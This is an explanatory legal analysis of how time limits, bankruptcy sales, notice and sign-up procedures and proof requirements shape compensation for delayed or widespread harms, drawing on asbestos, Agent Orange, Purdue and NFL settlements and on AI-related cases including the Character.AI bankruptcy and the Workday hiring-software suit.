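English judges have dealt with part of this problem by asking whether claimants could in practice sue elsewhere. In Lubbe v Cape (2000), more than 3,000 South Africans sued a British company over asbestos. South Africa was the natural place for the trial, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, let the claims continue in England because the claimants could not realistically pay for lawyers and experts at home. The same approach would help the 50,000 loan applicants keep their case in a court that could make the company pay. They would still need a law that treats a wrongly refused loan as a loss.

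## Deadlines and injuries that appear later

The first judge to rule on the Rohingya suit against Meta dismissed it because the refugees had sued too late. Time limits are especially hard on people whose injuries appear late. Five rules about time can end a claim. They start from different events and have different exceptions, though news reports tend to call them all deadlines.

### Five rules about time

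A limitation period is the time a person has to sue. The simplest kind starts on the day of the injury, which works for a car crash but not for a disease that develops slowly.

The discovery rule delays the start of the filing period until the person knew, or should have known, of the injury and usually of its cause. In Urie v. Thompson (1949), a railway fireman had breathed silica dust for about 30 years before a lung disease stopped him working. The railway argued that he should have sued years earlier. The US Supreme Court disagreed, because the deadline would then have passed before he could have known he had a claim.

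A long-stop, which American lawyers call a statute of repose, is a final deadline for suing, counted from a fixed event such as the sale of a product. It can expire before anyone notices the harm. The North Carolina homeowners in CTS v. Waldburger (2014) learned in 2009 that solvents from a former factory had contaminated their well water. The factory's owner had sold the land in 1987, and state law allowed claims for only ten years after the owner's last act. The Supreme Court held that this long-stop applied, although Congress had imposed a discovery rule on state limitation periods for such pollution.

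A law's start date limits it to later events or products. The law excludes people harmed by earlier ones, however quickly they act.

A bar date is the deadline for filing a claim against a bankrupt company. The judge sets one for each case, often only months ahead, so that the company can find out what it owes before it divides the money. A person who misses it ordinarily gets no share, even if years remain in the limitation period. Some laws also set a shorter deadline for notifying the defendant of a claim, such as the six months Michigan allows for certain claims against the state.

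### One injury, five dates

Suppose a start-up puts an AI radiotherapy-planning tool on the EU market on March 1, 2027. In May 2028, a hospital uses it to plan a young woman's cancer treatment, and the plan sends too much radiation to her heart. The start-up goes bankrupt in 2034. Doctors diagnose heart disease in June 2035, and in January 2036 a hospital review traces the disease to the software. The table applies the EU's new product liability rules and a bar date set by the bankruptcy judge.

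| Rule | Counted from | Effect on her claim |
|---|---|---|
| Law's start date (December 9, 2026) | The tool's arrival on the market | The new rules apply |
| Three-year limitation period without a discovery rule | Her treatment, May 2028 | Would end in May 2031, four years before the diagnosis |
| The same period with a discovery rule | The hospital review, January 2036 | Ends in January 2039 |
| Ten-year long-stop | The tool's arrival on the market | Ends on March 1, 2037 |
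| Bar date | The judge's order | Ended on September 30, 2034, before the diagnosis |

The discovery rule gives her until 2039 to sue, but the long-stop deadline ends her claim 22 months earlier, just over a year after she learns the cause. By then the start-up has probably paid out whatever it had, so her best hope is another defendant, such as the hospital or a company that imported the software.

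If the heart disease appeared in 2040 instead, the long-stop would give her more time. The EU rules extend it from ten years to 25 for a person who could not sue within ten because the injury was latent, meaning present but not yet apparent. She would have three years to sue after discovering the cause. In the original example, she probably could not use the extension because she knew enough to sue before the ten years ended.

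### What the EU directive covers

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that run on remote servers. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business. It also excludes information itself, so the text of an e-book is not a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a defect in the software or bad information.

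Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised harm to mental health;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for work.

The directive drops the 1985 law's €500 threshold for property damage, which helps people with small losses. But people cannot claim under it for purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. A tenant wrongly rejected by a screening tool therefore has no claim under the directive, even if she sues before the deadline.

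The three-year period starts when the person knew, or reasonably should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a company liable for it. This protects a patient who knows she is ill but has no reason to suspect the software. But a company could still argue that press coverage should have alerted her, the argument that defeated the Rohingya plaintiffs.

Because of the start date, people injured on the same day could fall under different laws. Someone hurt by a program that came onto the market in November 2026 has to rely on the 1985 law, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that law covers software. If an update, or an AI system's continued learning, substantially modifies a product, the modified version counts as a new product with its own start date and ten-year long-stop. Smaller updates change neither. Where safety rules set no other test, a change counts as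 substantial only if it raises or alters the danger and the maker did not foresee it in the original risk assessment. A company that replaces its model every few months may therefore face several long-stops for what its customers regard as one product, and claimants may have to find out which version they were using.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over a company's fault. Judges could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault caused what the AI system did, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, said in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

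Claims for financial loss or discrimination therefore depend largely on national law, including its deadlines. Spain's general civil code gives people one year from learning of an injury to sue for negligence. Germany gives them three years from the end of the year in which they found out, and France generally gives them five. If one lending program wrongly refused loans in Madrid and Paris, the applicant in Madrid could run out of time to sue years before the one in Paris.

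### The Agent Orange settlement

When illness develops slowly, the parties to a settlement have to decide what to do about future claimants, people already exposed who have not yet fallen ill. The Agent Orange settlement, for example, ended their claims without setting aside money for them.

American forces sprayed Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with the poison dioxin, over Vietnam in the 1960s and early 1970s. Veterans who later developed cancer and other diseases sued the manufacturers. In May 1984, just before trial, seven chemical companies settled for $180 million with a class of veterans that included some who were still healthy.

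The payment programme distributed about $197 million, including interest, to about 52,000 veterans or their survivors, an average of about $3,800 each. About 105,000 had applied. Applicants did not have to prove that Agent Orange had caused their illness, but they had to show exposure and either death or total disability. The programme covered only deaths and disabilities that occurred by the end of 1994.

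Joe Isaacson learned in 1996 that he had lymphoma, and Daniel Stephenson learned in 1998 that he had bone marrow cancer. Both had served in Vietnam and sued the manufacturers. Judge Jack Weinstein, who had approved the settlement, dismissed their suits because they belonged to the class and had given up their claims.

In Stephenson v. Dow (2001), the Second Circuit reversed Weinstein's decision. The settlement had ended all future claims but provided money only for people who fell ill by 1994. The court relied on Amchem, the asbestos ruling on divided classes, and held that nobody had adequately represented veterans who fell ill after that, so the settlement did not bind the two men. In 1993, while the programme was still paying claims, the same court had held that the settlement did bind other late claimants.

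The Supreme Court split four to four on Stephenson's case in 2003, which left the ruling in place without making it a national precedent. The Court sent Isaacson's case back on a separate question about which court should hear it. Weinstein dismissed both men's claims again, this time because the companies had made the herbicide to the government's specifications, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2008.

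### The Manville trust and section 524(g)

Johns-Manville, once the largest American maker of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It faced about 16,000 lawsuits and expected many more, because mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. In 1984, the bankruptcy judge appointed a lawyer to represent people who were not yet ill.

The trust that took over Manville's asbestos claims opened in 1988 and at first paid them in full. Its planners had expected at most about 100,000 claims over its lifetime. By 1990 it had received about 150,000, and it ran short of cash. After several years of litigation, it began paying a fixed percentage of each claim's value in 1995.

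The payment percentage is the trust's money divided by the total value of present and expected future claims. Suppose a trust has $1 billion, present claims worth $4 billion and future claims worth an estimated $6 billion. Everyone gets 10% of the value of their claim. If the trust ignored future claimants, it could pay present claimants 25%, but it would have nothing left for later ones. If the estimate of future claims rose to $16 billion, the percentage would fall to 5%.

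The table applies Manville's percentages to a mesothelioma claim valued at $350,000, the figure the trust adopted in the early 2000s. Earlier values were different, so the first two amounts are only illustrations.

| Period | Payment percentage | Payment on a $350,000 claim |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 100% | $350,000 |
| From 1995 | 10% | $35,000 |
| From 2001 | 5% | $17,500 |
| From 2008 | 7.5% | $26,250 |
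| More recently | 5.1% | $17,850 |

Early claimants kept what the Manville trust had paid them, so people who fell ill later bore most of the cost of the bad forecast.

In 1994, Congress wrote a version of the Manville arrangement into section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code. A judge can order everyone with an asbestos claim against the company, now or in the future, to collect only from a trust. The conditions include the following:

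1. The judge appoints a representative for future claimants.
2. At least 75% of the present claimants who vote approve the plan.
3. The trust has the right to take a majority of the voting shares in the company, its parent or a subsidiary if certain events occur.
4. The trust has rules, such as a payment percentage, that give reasonable assurance that it will treat present and future claims in much the same way.

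The representative's clients cannot hire, instruct or dismiss him, and the bankrupt company usually proposes the candidate. In a 2022 talc case, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, required the representative to be an independent and effective advocate. It still approved a representative whose law firm had worked for some of the company's insurers in another dispute.

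Section 524(g) applies only to asbestos, but judges have appointed similar representatives in other bankruptcies. When the Boy Scouts of America filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in 2020 over sexual abuse claims, one lawyer represented victims who were still under 18 and those who had repressed their memories. Adults who remembered the abuse had about nine months to file, and about 82,000 claims arrived.

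### The bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI-generated characters. Several families sued the company, alleging that their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using the service (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). The company settled a number of these suits in 2026 (Harrison Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026). The best known, which Megan Garcia brought over the death of her 14-year-old son, ended in October (Jones, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, 2026).

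Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that it would sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". In such a sale, creditors must seek payment from the sale proceeds rather than from the buyer. Buyers had a clear reason to want this protection, as the company's banker blamed the lawsuits and regulatory trouble for deterring bidders, Rijo reported in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (2026).

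A new company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the service. It bid more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million to license some of the technology. The court hearing on both sales was scheduled for December 7 and 8, according to Character.ai's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), so Judge Brendan Shannon had not ruled on them by December 5. Character.ai hopes to complete the sales around December 31.

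The buyer specifically wants protection from users' claims. The contract it signed on November 16, before raising its bid, requires that, before the sale closes, a court order find the buyer not liable for "any user interactions" (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). If Shannon grants such an order, a teenager who used the service in 2025 and falls ill in 2032 would have to overcome that order before she could sue the new owner.

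Injured users have had little help in Character.AI's bankruptcy so far. No bar date for their claims appears to have become public by December 5. The company told the court on October 13 that nobody had appointed an official committee of unsecured creditors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The sale notice of November 5 named the lawyers for the company and for Disney, but referred only to "any" such committee without naming its lawyers. There is no sign of a representative for future claimants either. The US Trustee, who oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed a privacy ombudsman on November 18, but that role concerns users' data, which 42 attorneys general also raised in their objections.

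The company's announcement to users, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), answers questions about subscriptions and chats but does not explain how to file a claim for an injury. Objections to the sale were due by November 18, 13 days after the company posted the notice on its blog. The final sale rules dropped a clause that would have treated silence as consent, according to Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026).

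### Can the sale end claims that nobody has yet?

The Third Circuit ruled on a similar problem in the Grossman's case (2010). In 1977, a woman had bought building materials containing asbestos from a chain of shops that went bankrupt 20 years later. She developed mesothelioma after the bankruptcy was over. The court held that her claim dated from her exposure, so the bankruptcy could have ended it before she had any symptoms. Whether it did depended on fairness, including what notice she received, whether she could have known she was at risk, and whether the company could have set up a trust for people like her.

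On that reasoning, a child who used Character.AI before October 12, 2026 may already have a claim for an undiagnosed illness. State laws often pause the limitation period until a child turns 18, but a bar date does not pause automatically. Parents can file for their children, though few would for a child who seems well.

Courts have sometimes, but not always, protected buyers of bankrupt companies' businesses from earlier claims. In 2003, the Third Circuit allowed American Airlines to buy the bankrupt airline TWA free of employees' discrimination claims. In 2016, the Second Circuit refused to protect the buyer of General Motors' business from certain claims over faulty ignition switches, because the old company knew or should have known of the defect and had not told the drivers. Character Technologies has known since at least 2024 that families blamed its chatbots for serious harm. It can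 also contact its users, which asbestos companies usually could not do. A general notice on a blog might therefore not be enough to bind those users.

This gives the buyer its own reason to want a representative for future claimants, because an order is more likely to withstand a challenge in 2032 if somebody argued for those users in 2026. The Boy Scouts case is a close model from the same court, because it involved people who were too young to act for themselves.

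A representative would still have little money to bargain over. The two sales bring in at most $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts. The News International reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At that rate, it would lose another $21 million to $24 million between the filing and the end of December. About 2.1 million American accounts belong to minors. If one in a thousand of those users later developed a serious illness because of the service, a reserve of 10% of the cash would give each of the 2,100 about $2,100 and leave about $4.5 million less for other creditors.

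The case could also destroy evidence that future claimants might need. The company says that accounts of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. Jones argues that Shannon should pause the sale of the data and models until it is clear whether the company obtained the data lawfully, and cites cases in which regulators made companies destroy models. Deleting the chats would protect children's privacy but would also remove the best record of what a chatbot told them. Users can export their own chats, but a family that doesn't suspect harm has no reason to.

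Google may remain a defendant. Garcia also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired the company's founders. In Harrington v. Purdue Pharma (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan generally cannot end claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless the claimants consent. Future claimants would still have to show that Google was responsible for a service run by another company.

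### Short deadlines and long ones

When legislators set time limits, their first concern is usually that evidence will be lost. Witnesses forget and companies discard records, so a trial 20 years later may be unfair to a defendant who did nothing wrong. AI can make this worse, because a company may have replaced the model several times and be unable to reproduce what it did. But software costs much less to preserve than a factory, so how much evidence survives depends largely on what the law makes companies keep. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires companies to keep technical documents for at least ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. A person who relies on the 25-year long-stop could therefore find that the maker lawfully deleted the relevant logs decades earlier.

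Insurance provides a better argument for a fixed end, because insurers have trouble setting a price when they cannot tell when claims will stop. Lloyd's of London lost about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992, largely on old policies that had to cover American asbestos and pollution claims. Many insurers now sell liability policies that pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. Under such a policy, a longer legal deadline may leave the insured company or its victims to bear the loss.

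Bidders will also pay more for finality. If buyers of Character.AI had to accept unlimited claims from past users, they would offer less, and people who are already injured would share a smaller sum. The weakness in this argument is that present creditors receive the higher price, while future claimants lose the right to sue the buyer.

The case of Hans Moor, a Swiss mechanic who worked with asbestos until 1978, illustrates the argument for longer limits. He learned in 2004 that he had mesothelioma, but Swiss law ended such claims ten years after exposure, so his had expired by 1988. In 2014, the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had denied his family access to a court by applying this rule to people who could not have known they were ill. Switzerland has since extended the limit for personal injury to 20 years, which would have ended his claim in 1998. Even 25 years, the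 longest period in the EU directive, would have run out in 2003, the year before his diagnosis.

Legislators can also reopen expired claims. Until 1986, New York counted the time to sue from exposure, which shut out many women who developed cancer or infertility decades after their mothers took DES, a pregnancy drug. The legislature then began counting from the discovery of the injury. It also gave people with expired claims one more year to sue, but only if their claims involved DES, asbestos or one of three other substances.

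More time to sue does little by itself to compensate people whose injuries appear later. Stephenson won the right to bring his claim years after the Agent Orange deadline but recovered nothing from the manufacturers. The Manville trust pays only about 5% of a claim's value, but it has kept paying people who fall ill decades after their exposure because it reserves money for them.

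## Notice, sign-up and proof

A compensation fund such as the Manville trust helps only victims who hear about it, file a claim and have evidence to support it. The suit over Workday's hiring software shows how hard each step can be when an AI system may have caused the harm.

### Applicants who never saw a score

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and was rejected every time. Some rejections arrived within an hour, or outside business hours. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California thought this made it plausible that an algorithm was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him argue disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected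 group more than others, whether or not anyone intended that.

Under the federal age discrimination law, which protects people aged 40 and over, applicants can sue together only in an opt-in collective action, not an opt-out class action. The judge decides early, mostly on the plaintiffs' allegations, whether to let them notify other people. After both sides exchange evidence, the defendant can ask the judge to break up the group.

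Judge Lin allowed notice on May 16, 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". Lin interpreted that phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

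One of the AI features, Candidate Skills Match, rates the fit between an applicant and a job as strong, good, fair or low. Lin wrote that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, and left the parties to settle the cutoff. She excluded applicants whom the software had filtered only by criteria the employer chose, because Workday's product would then have worked like a spreadsheet.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period, so a notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that the definition would exclude many of them, and that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Under Workday's argument, the more people a company had harmed, the safer it would have been from a collective action.

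Finding the people concerned was harder, because applicants cannot tell from a rejection what rating they received or whether the employer had switched on the AI. Workday could see which customers had enabled AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's rating. Lin suggested using graduation dates to estimate age. In May, she expected the parties to contact people individually and to use advertising as a fallback.

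The plan she adopted in August, in the same court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), relied on advertising after all. The plaintiffs had to pay for notices on social media, "and not on the Workday platform", where many of the people affected were presumably still looking for work. Anyone who saw a notice then went through several steps:

1. The applicant filled in an online form, listing from memory every employer they had applied to through Workday since September 2020.
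2. An administrator compared the answers with a list from Workday of employers that had used its AI features, and with common misspellings of their names. People with no match could not join.
3. People with a match could sign up, but the lawyers would give their names to those employers in order to find out how the software had rated them.
4. The plaintiffs would later have to prove that the AI had not recommended them.

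The plaintiffs had wanted applicants to pick employers from a list. Workday said this would be unfair to its customers and could hurt its competitive position, and Lin agreed that disclosing its general customer list could do harm, HR Dive reported. Applicants therefore had to remember applications up to five years old. Some may also have hesitated to tell prospective employers that they had joined a discrimination suit.

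The deadline to join the Workday lawsuit was March 7, 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*. More than 15,000 people joined, Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reported. Nobody has published the number who were eligible, but if it was only one million, about 1.5% signed up. A judgment will not bind the others, but most of them have probably lost their federal age claims, because an applicant normally has to complain to a government agency within 180 or 300 days of the rejection.

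### The 2026 rulings in Mobley

In January 2026, Lin questioned whether the plaintiffs' lawyers could handle a class, saying there were signs they had been "asleep at the wheel". On March 6, she ruled that job applicants, as well as employees, can claim disparate impact under the age law. HR Dive (2026) noted that two federal appeals courts have held the opposite. If the Ninth Circuit eventually agrees with those courts, all 15,000 people will lose their federal age claims, however good their evidence. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately.

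In June, a judge in the Northern District of California held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs cannot use what may be the most direct evidence of how the tools treat older people. The same month, Lin let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there. State claims can proceed as an opt-out class action, which would cover applicants who never saw a notice.

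The plaintiffs asked in September for certification of classes covering race, sex, age and disability, according to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the classes on November 10 and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, arguing that there is "no evidence" that its AI assessed the overwhelming majority of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data Workday and its customers handed over did not include it.

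Workday also pointed out that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on one of the challenged features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is a fair argument against inferring bias from a string of rejections. It also means that applicants could not tell from their own experience which employers had used the AI. The proof they need is in the files of Workday and its customers. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

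### Suing for everyone in England

In *Lloyd v Google LLC* (2021), a unanimous UK Supreme Court decision, Lord Leggatt gave two examples of how few people join claims that require them to sign up. After an employee of the supermarket chain Morrisons put staff data online, fewer than 10,000 of about 100,000 affected workers joined a claim. After sportswear sellers fixed the price of replica football shirts, 130 of at least 1.2 million people joined, or roughly one in 10,000. Leggatt attributed the low numbers to people not hearing about the case, or doing nothing when joining takes effort and the benefit is uncertain. Lawyers also have to check and advise each person who joins, which can cost more than a claim for a few hundred pounds is worth.

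Britain allows opt-out class actions only in competition cases, so Richard Lloyd, backed by a litigation funder, tried to use an old rule that lets one person sue for others with "the same interest". He alleged that for several months in 2011 and 2012 Google bypassed the privacy settings on iPhones and tracked their owners' browsing to sell advertising. He claimed on behalf of more than four million people, and his lawyers suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total.

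Lloyd accepted that he could not use this rule if a judge had to assess each person's loss separately. He therefore asked for the same sum for everyone, as compensation for losing control of their data, without evidence about any individual. The Supreme Court refused because, under the data protection law of the time, each person had to show that Google had used their data unlawfully and that they had suffered damage as a result.

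Lloyd's claim relied only on the fact that Google had placed a tracking file on every class member's phone. Some owners might have visited hundreds of websites where Google recorded their health or religion, and others only one. Lloyd's lawyers also proposed charging Google what it would have paid for permission. JHA's *Lloyd v Google LLC* explains that the Court valued permission to place the file, without collecting or using any data, at zero.

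An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a hospital wrongly shares a million patients' records with an AI company.

| What the record contains | Patients | Value of each claim | Total if everyone sued alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric or HIV treatment | 1,000 | £10,000 | £10 million |
| An ordinary illness the patient had kept private | 99,000 | £500 | £49.5 million |
| One unremarkable visit | 900,000 | £0 | £0 |

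The patients' separate claims add up to £59.5 million. A representative who sues for all million patients can claim for each only what the patient with the weakest claim could, which is nothing, so the combined claim is worth nothing. Suing only for the first 1,000 would produce a more valuable claim but leave out 99,000 people with real losses.

In October 2015, the Royal Free hospital trust in London sent DeepMind, Google's AI company, the records of about 1.6 million identifiable patients for an app to warn doctors of kidney injury. Data transfers continued until September 29, 2017, according to 11KBW's *Court of Appeal hands down judgment on the use of representative actions*. Most patients had no reason to know about this. Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, sued on behalf of all of them for misuse of private information.

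A High Court judge threw out Prismall's representative claim for misuse of private information, and three Court of Appeal judges rejected his appeal in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd* (2024). UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) describes the test as whether the claim of the "lowest common denominator" member of the group would fail. That claim would fail because a patient whose record showed only a brief and harmless visit might have no case. The judges thought a representative claim of this kind "is always going to be very difficult to bring" (quoted in Evans, *Representative actions for mis-use of private information*, 2024).

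After these rulings, a representative can still claim damages if everyone lost the same amount, for example because an AI service charged every subscriber the same unlawful £5 fee. A representative can also ask a court to rule only that the defendant broke the law, after which each person sues for their own loss. Lloyd had not tried this because a ruling on liability alone produces no damages from which to repay a funder, and people would again have to opt in to the second stage.

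The Court's reasoning protects defendants from paying for injuries that nobody suffered. Without it, Google might have had to pay £750 each to people whose phones it barely tracked. But the same reasoning lets a company keep the gain from a wrong that seriously harmed some people if it also had minor effects on many others.

### How many people claim

The Federal Trade Commission's 2019 study *Consumers and Class Actions* provides the best American evidence on how many members of opt-out classes file claims. The agency ordered large settlement administrators to hand over their data and analysed 149 consumer settlements. It calculated each claims rate by dividing the number of claims by the number of people sent a notice. Among settlements that required a claim form, the median rate was 9%. The average weighted by the number of notices was 4%, because the largest notice campaigns had lower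 claims rates.

On average, about 10% of people who were mailed a packet containing a claim form filed a claim, compared with about 3% of those who were emailed. The study compared different cases rather than running an experiment, so the gap may have other causes, such as administrators using email where payments were smaller. The study also leaves out class members who were not notified individually, such as the people in Clearview's database, and their claims rate is probably lower still.

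In the same study, the median share of cheques cashed was 77%, which suggests that many more people drop out at the claim form than at the cashing stage. A defendant or government agency that already has the names and amounts can pay people without requiring a form, as some governments have done when refunding unlawful debts.

A British train-fare case did much worse. Justin Gutmann, a consumer campaigner, argued that train companies had overcharged passengers with London travel passes for parts of journeys the pass already covered. In 2024, the Competition Appeal Tribunal approved a settlement with the former operator of South Western Trains, which agreed to pay passengers up to £25 million. Passengers claimed £216,485, about 0.9% of the maximum. The trips dated from 2015 to 2017, so passengers had to describe journeys at least seven years old. An opt-out settlement worth millions on paper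 can therefore pay class members very little. The 0.9% figure does not mean that only one victim in 100 was paid, because the £25 million was a negotiated ceiling and may have exceeded the real loss.

Owners claimed 91.3% of the listed works in the Anthropic book settlement, where the administrator had names and addresses and the settlement was worth about $3,000 per work.

### Proving a prescription

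People who hear of a settlement and sign up can still be turned down because they lack documents. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, filed for bankruptcy in 2019 after lawsuits blamed its marketing for addiction and deaths. After the Supreme Court rejected the first plan, a judge approved a new one in November 2025 that included about $865 million for individual victims. Roughly 139,000 people had active claims.

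To be paid, a claimant has to show that a doctor prescribed one of Purdue's opioids. Lawyers in the case expected people with prescriptions lasting at least six months to get about $16,000 before fees, and people with shorter ones to get about $8,000. Many claimants had no proof of a prescription and will get nothing.

OxyContin went on sale in 1996, but federal rules require pharmacies to keep records of controlled drugs for only two years, and other records can be lost when doctors retire or clinics close. People who spent years addicted, homeless or in prison are less likely to have kept their papers than people who recovered quickly, so a rule requiring proof of a prescription may exclude some of the people harmed most. It also excludes people who became addicted to pills they got from a friend or dealer, even if Purdue made the pills.

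Several companies made opioids, and requiring a prescription is the simplest way to link an injury to Purdue. Because the fund is fixed, excluding some claimants also raises the payments to the rest. If half of the 139,000 had no prescription, an equal split would give the others about $12,400 each instead of $6,200. The higher payments would go to other victims, which makes this a stronger defence of the rule than the need to protect Purdue.

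### Race in the NFL's test scores

A rule of proof can also treat two people with the same injury differently. Under a settlement that took effect in 2017, America's National Football League pays retired players with dementia and some other brain diseases. Players without another qualifying diagnosis take tests of memory and thinking, and a doctor compares their scores with those of healthy people of similar background. Until 2021, many doctors used separate comparison groups for Black and white players, and the Black group had lower average scores. Under this method, a Black player had to score lower than a white player to count as impaired.

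The usual formula gives an average person 50 points:

adjusted score = 50 + 10 × (raw score − group average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose two players of the same age and education each have a raw score of 70, the standard deviation is 10, and anyone with an adjusted score below 37 counts as impaired. If the average is 85 for the white group and 80 for the Black group, the white player's adjusted score is 35 and the Black player's is 40. Only the white player qualifies, although their answers were equally good. (The numbers are invented.)

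Neuropsychologists had developed these adjustments partly to avoid misdiagnosing healthy Black patients, whose scores can reflect poorer schooling. That concern is reasonable in a clinic, where a false diagnosis can lead to needless treatment. In a compensation scheme, using the adjustments meant assuming that each Black player had started with lower ability, which hid part of any decline.

Two former players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. Judge Anita Brody dismissed their suit but ordered the parties to negotiate over race-based scoring. The NFL agreed to drop it in 2021, and Brody approved new, race-neutral scoring in March 2022. When experts rescored the existing tests of 646 Black players, 61 met the standard for dementia and about 250 more showed an earlier decline that entitled them to further testing or care.

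AI could repeat this mistake on a larger scale if a claims administrator used software trained on past decisions to sort new claims. A model trained on the NFL's earlier results would have learned to reject Black players without anyone giving it a rule about race.

### What proof keeps out

Administrators demand proof because some claims are false. In 2005, Janis Jack, a federal judge in Texas, examined about 10,000 claims for silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. Twelve doctors had diagnosed more than 9,000 of the claimants. About 60% of the claimants whose names lawyers could check against the Manville trust's files had already claimed for asbestos disease, although doctors very rarely find both illnesses in one person. Jack concluded that lawyers, doctors and screening companies had manufactured the diagnoses for money. In 2018, the NFL said that reviewers had recommended rejecting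 more than 400 claims under its settlement because of evidence of fraud, and that one law firm had coached players on how to fail the tests.

These cases are good evidence that false claims can arrive in large numbers when payments are high and lawyers recruit the claimants. They are weaker evidence for requiring more paperwork, because the silicosis claimants already had signed diagnoses. Jack found the problem because the defendants' lawyers compared the claims with another trust's records and questioned the doctors under oath. A person with a false claim and a cooperative doctor could pass a document test that an honest claimant with lost records would fail.

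The risk also depends on the size of the payment. Few people would invent a medical history for £5, but a program can now fill in thousands of claim forms for small sums. An administrator can address this by limiting payments to one per verified person and checking a random sample of claims. For larger payments, the better check is often a record that the claimant does not control, such as a pharmacy's database or an employer's file of AI ratings. A settlement could require the company that holds the record to search it, so that each victim does not have to ask for a copy.

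## Victim compensation funds

A lawsuit usually requires proof of fault and causation. A victim compensation fund does not require proof of fault, and many funds do not require proof of causation either. Instead, claimants must meet criteria set in advance, which may include having been in a certain place between certain dates, having a listed illness, and filing on time. Paperwork requirements can also shut out people with honest claims.

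Funds usually presume causation instead of requiring proof of it, much as asbestos trusts do with their medical criteria. Suppose 1,000 people in a town would ordinarily get a certain cancer, and pollution raises the number to 1,200. The chance that pollution caused any given patient's cancer is then one in six. A court that asks whether pollution more probably than not caused a patient's cancer would compensate none of them, unless other evidence tied a particular patient's cancer to the pollution. A fund that presumes causation would compensate all 1,200, including the 1,000 who would have fallen ill anyway.

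### The September 11th fund

Congress created the first September 11th fund eleven days after the 2001 attacks, largely to protect the airlines from ruinous lawsuits. Families who accepted its money gave up the right to sue the airlines. The fund paid about $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 injured people. About 97% of eligible families took part, and the average payment for a death was about $2 million.

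The eligibility rules of the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund suited burns and broken bones, but not illnesses caused by dust. Thousands of people who cleared the World Trade Center rubble or lived nearby were excluded because they developed lung disease after the fund had closed or had worked at the site too late to qualify. More than 10,000 workers sued New York City and its contractors, and settled in 2010 for at least $625 million. Congress then reopened the fund with an act named after James Zadroga, a New York detective who had died after working at the site.

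| Rule | First fund | Reopened fund |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The crash sites and their immediate surroundings | Also Manhattan south of Canal Street, and the places where crews moved or dumped debris |
| Time of exposure | Within 12 hours of the crashes, or 96 for rescue workers | Until May 30, 2002 |
| Harm | Death, or an injury that a doctor treated within about three days | Physical illnesses linked to the attacks, including many cancers since 2012 |
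| Deadline for claims | December 22, 2003 | October 1, 2090 |
| Money | No fixed limit | About $2.8 billion at first, no limit since 2019 |

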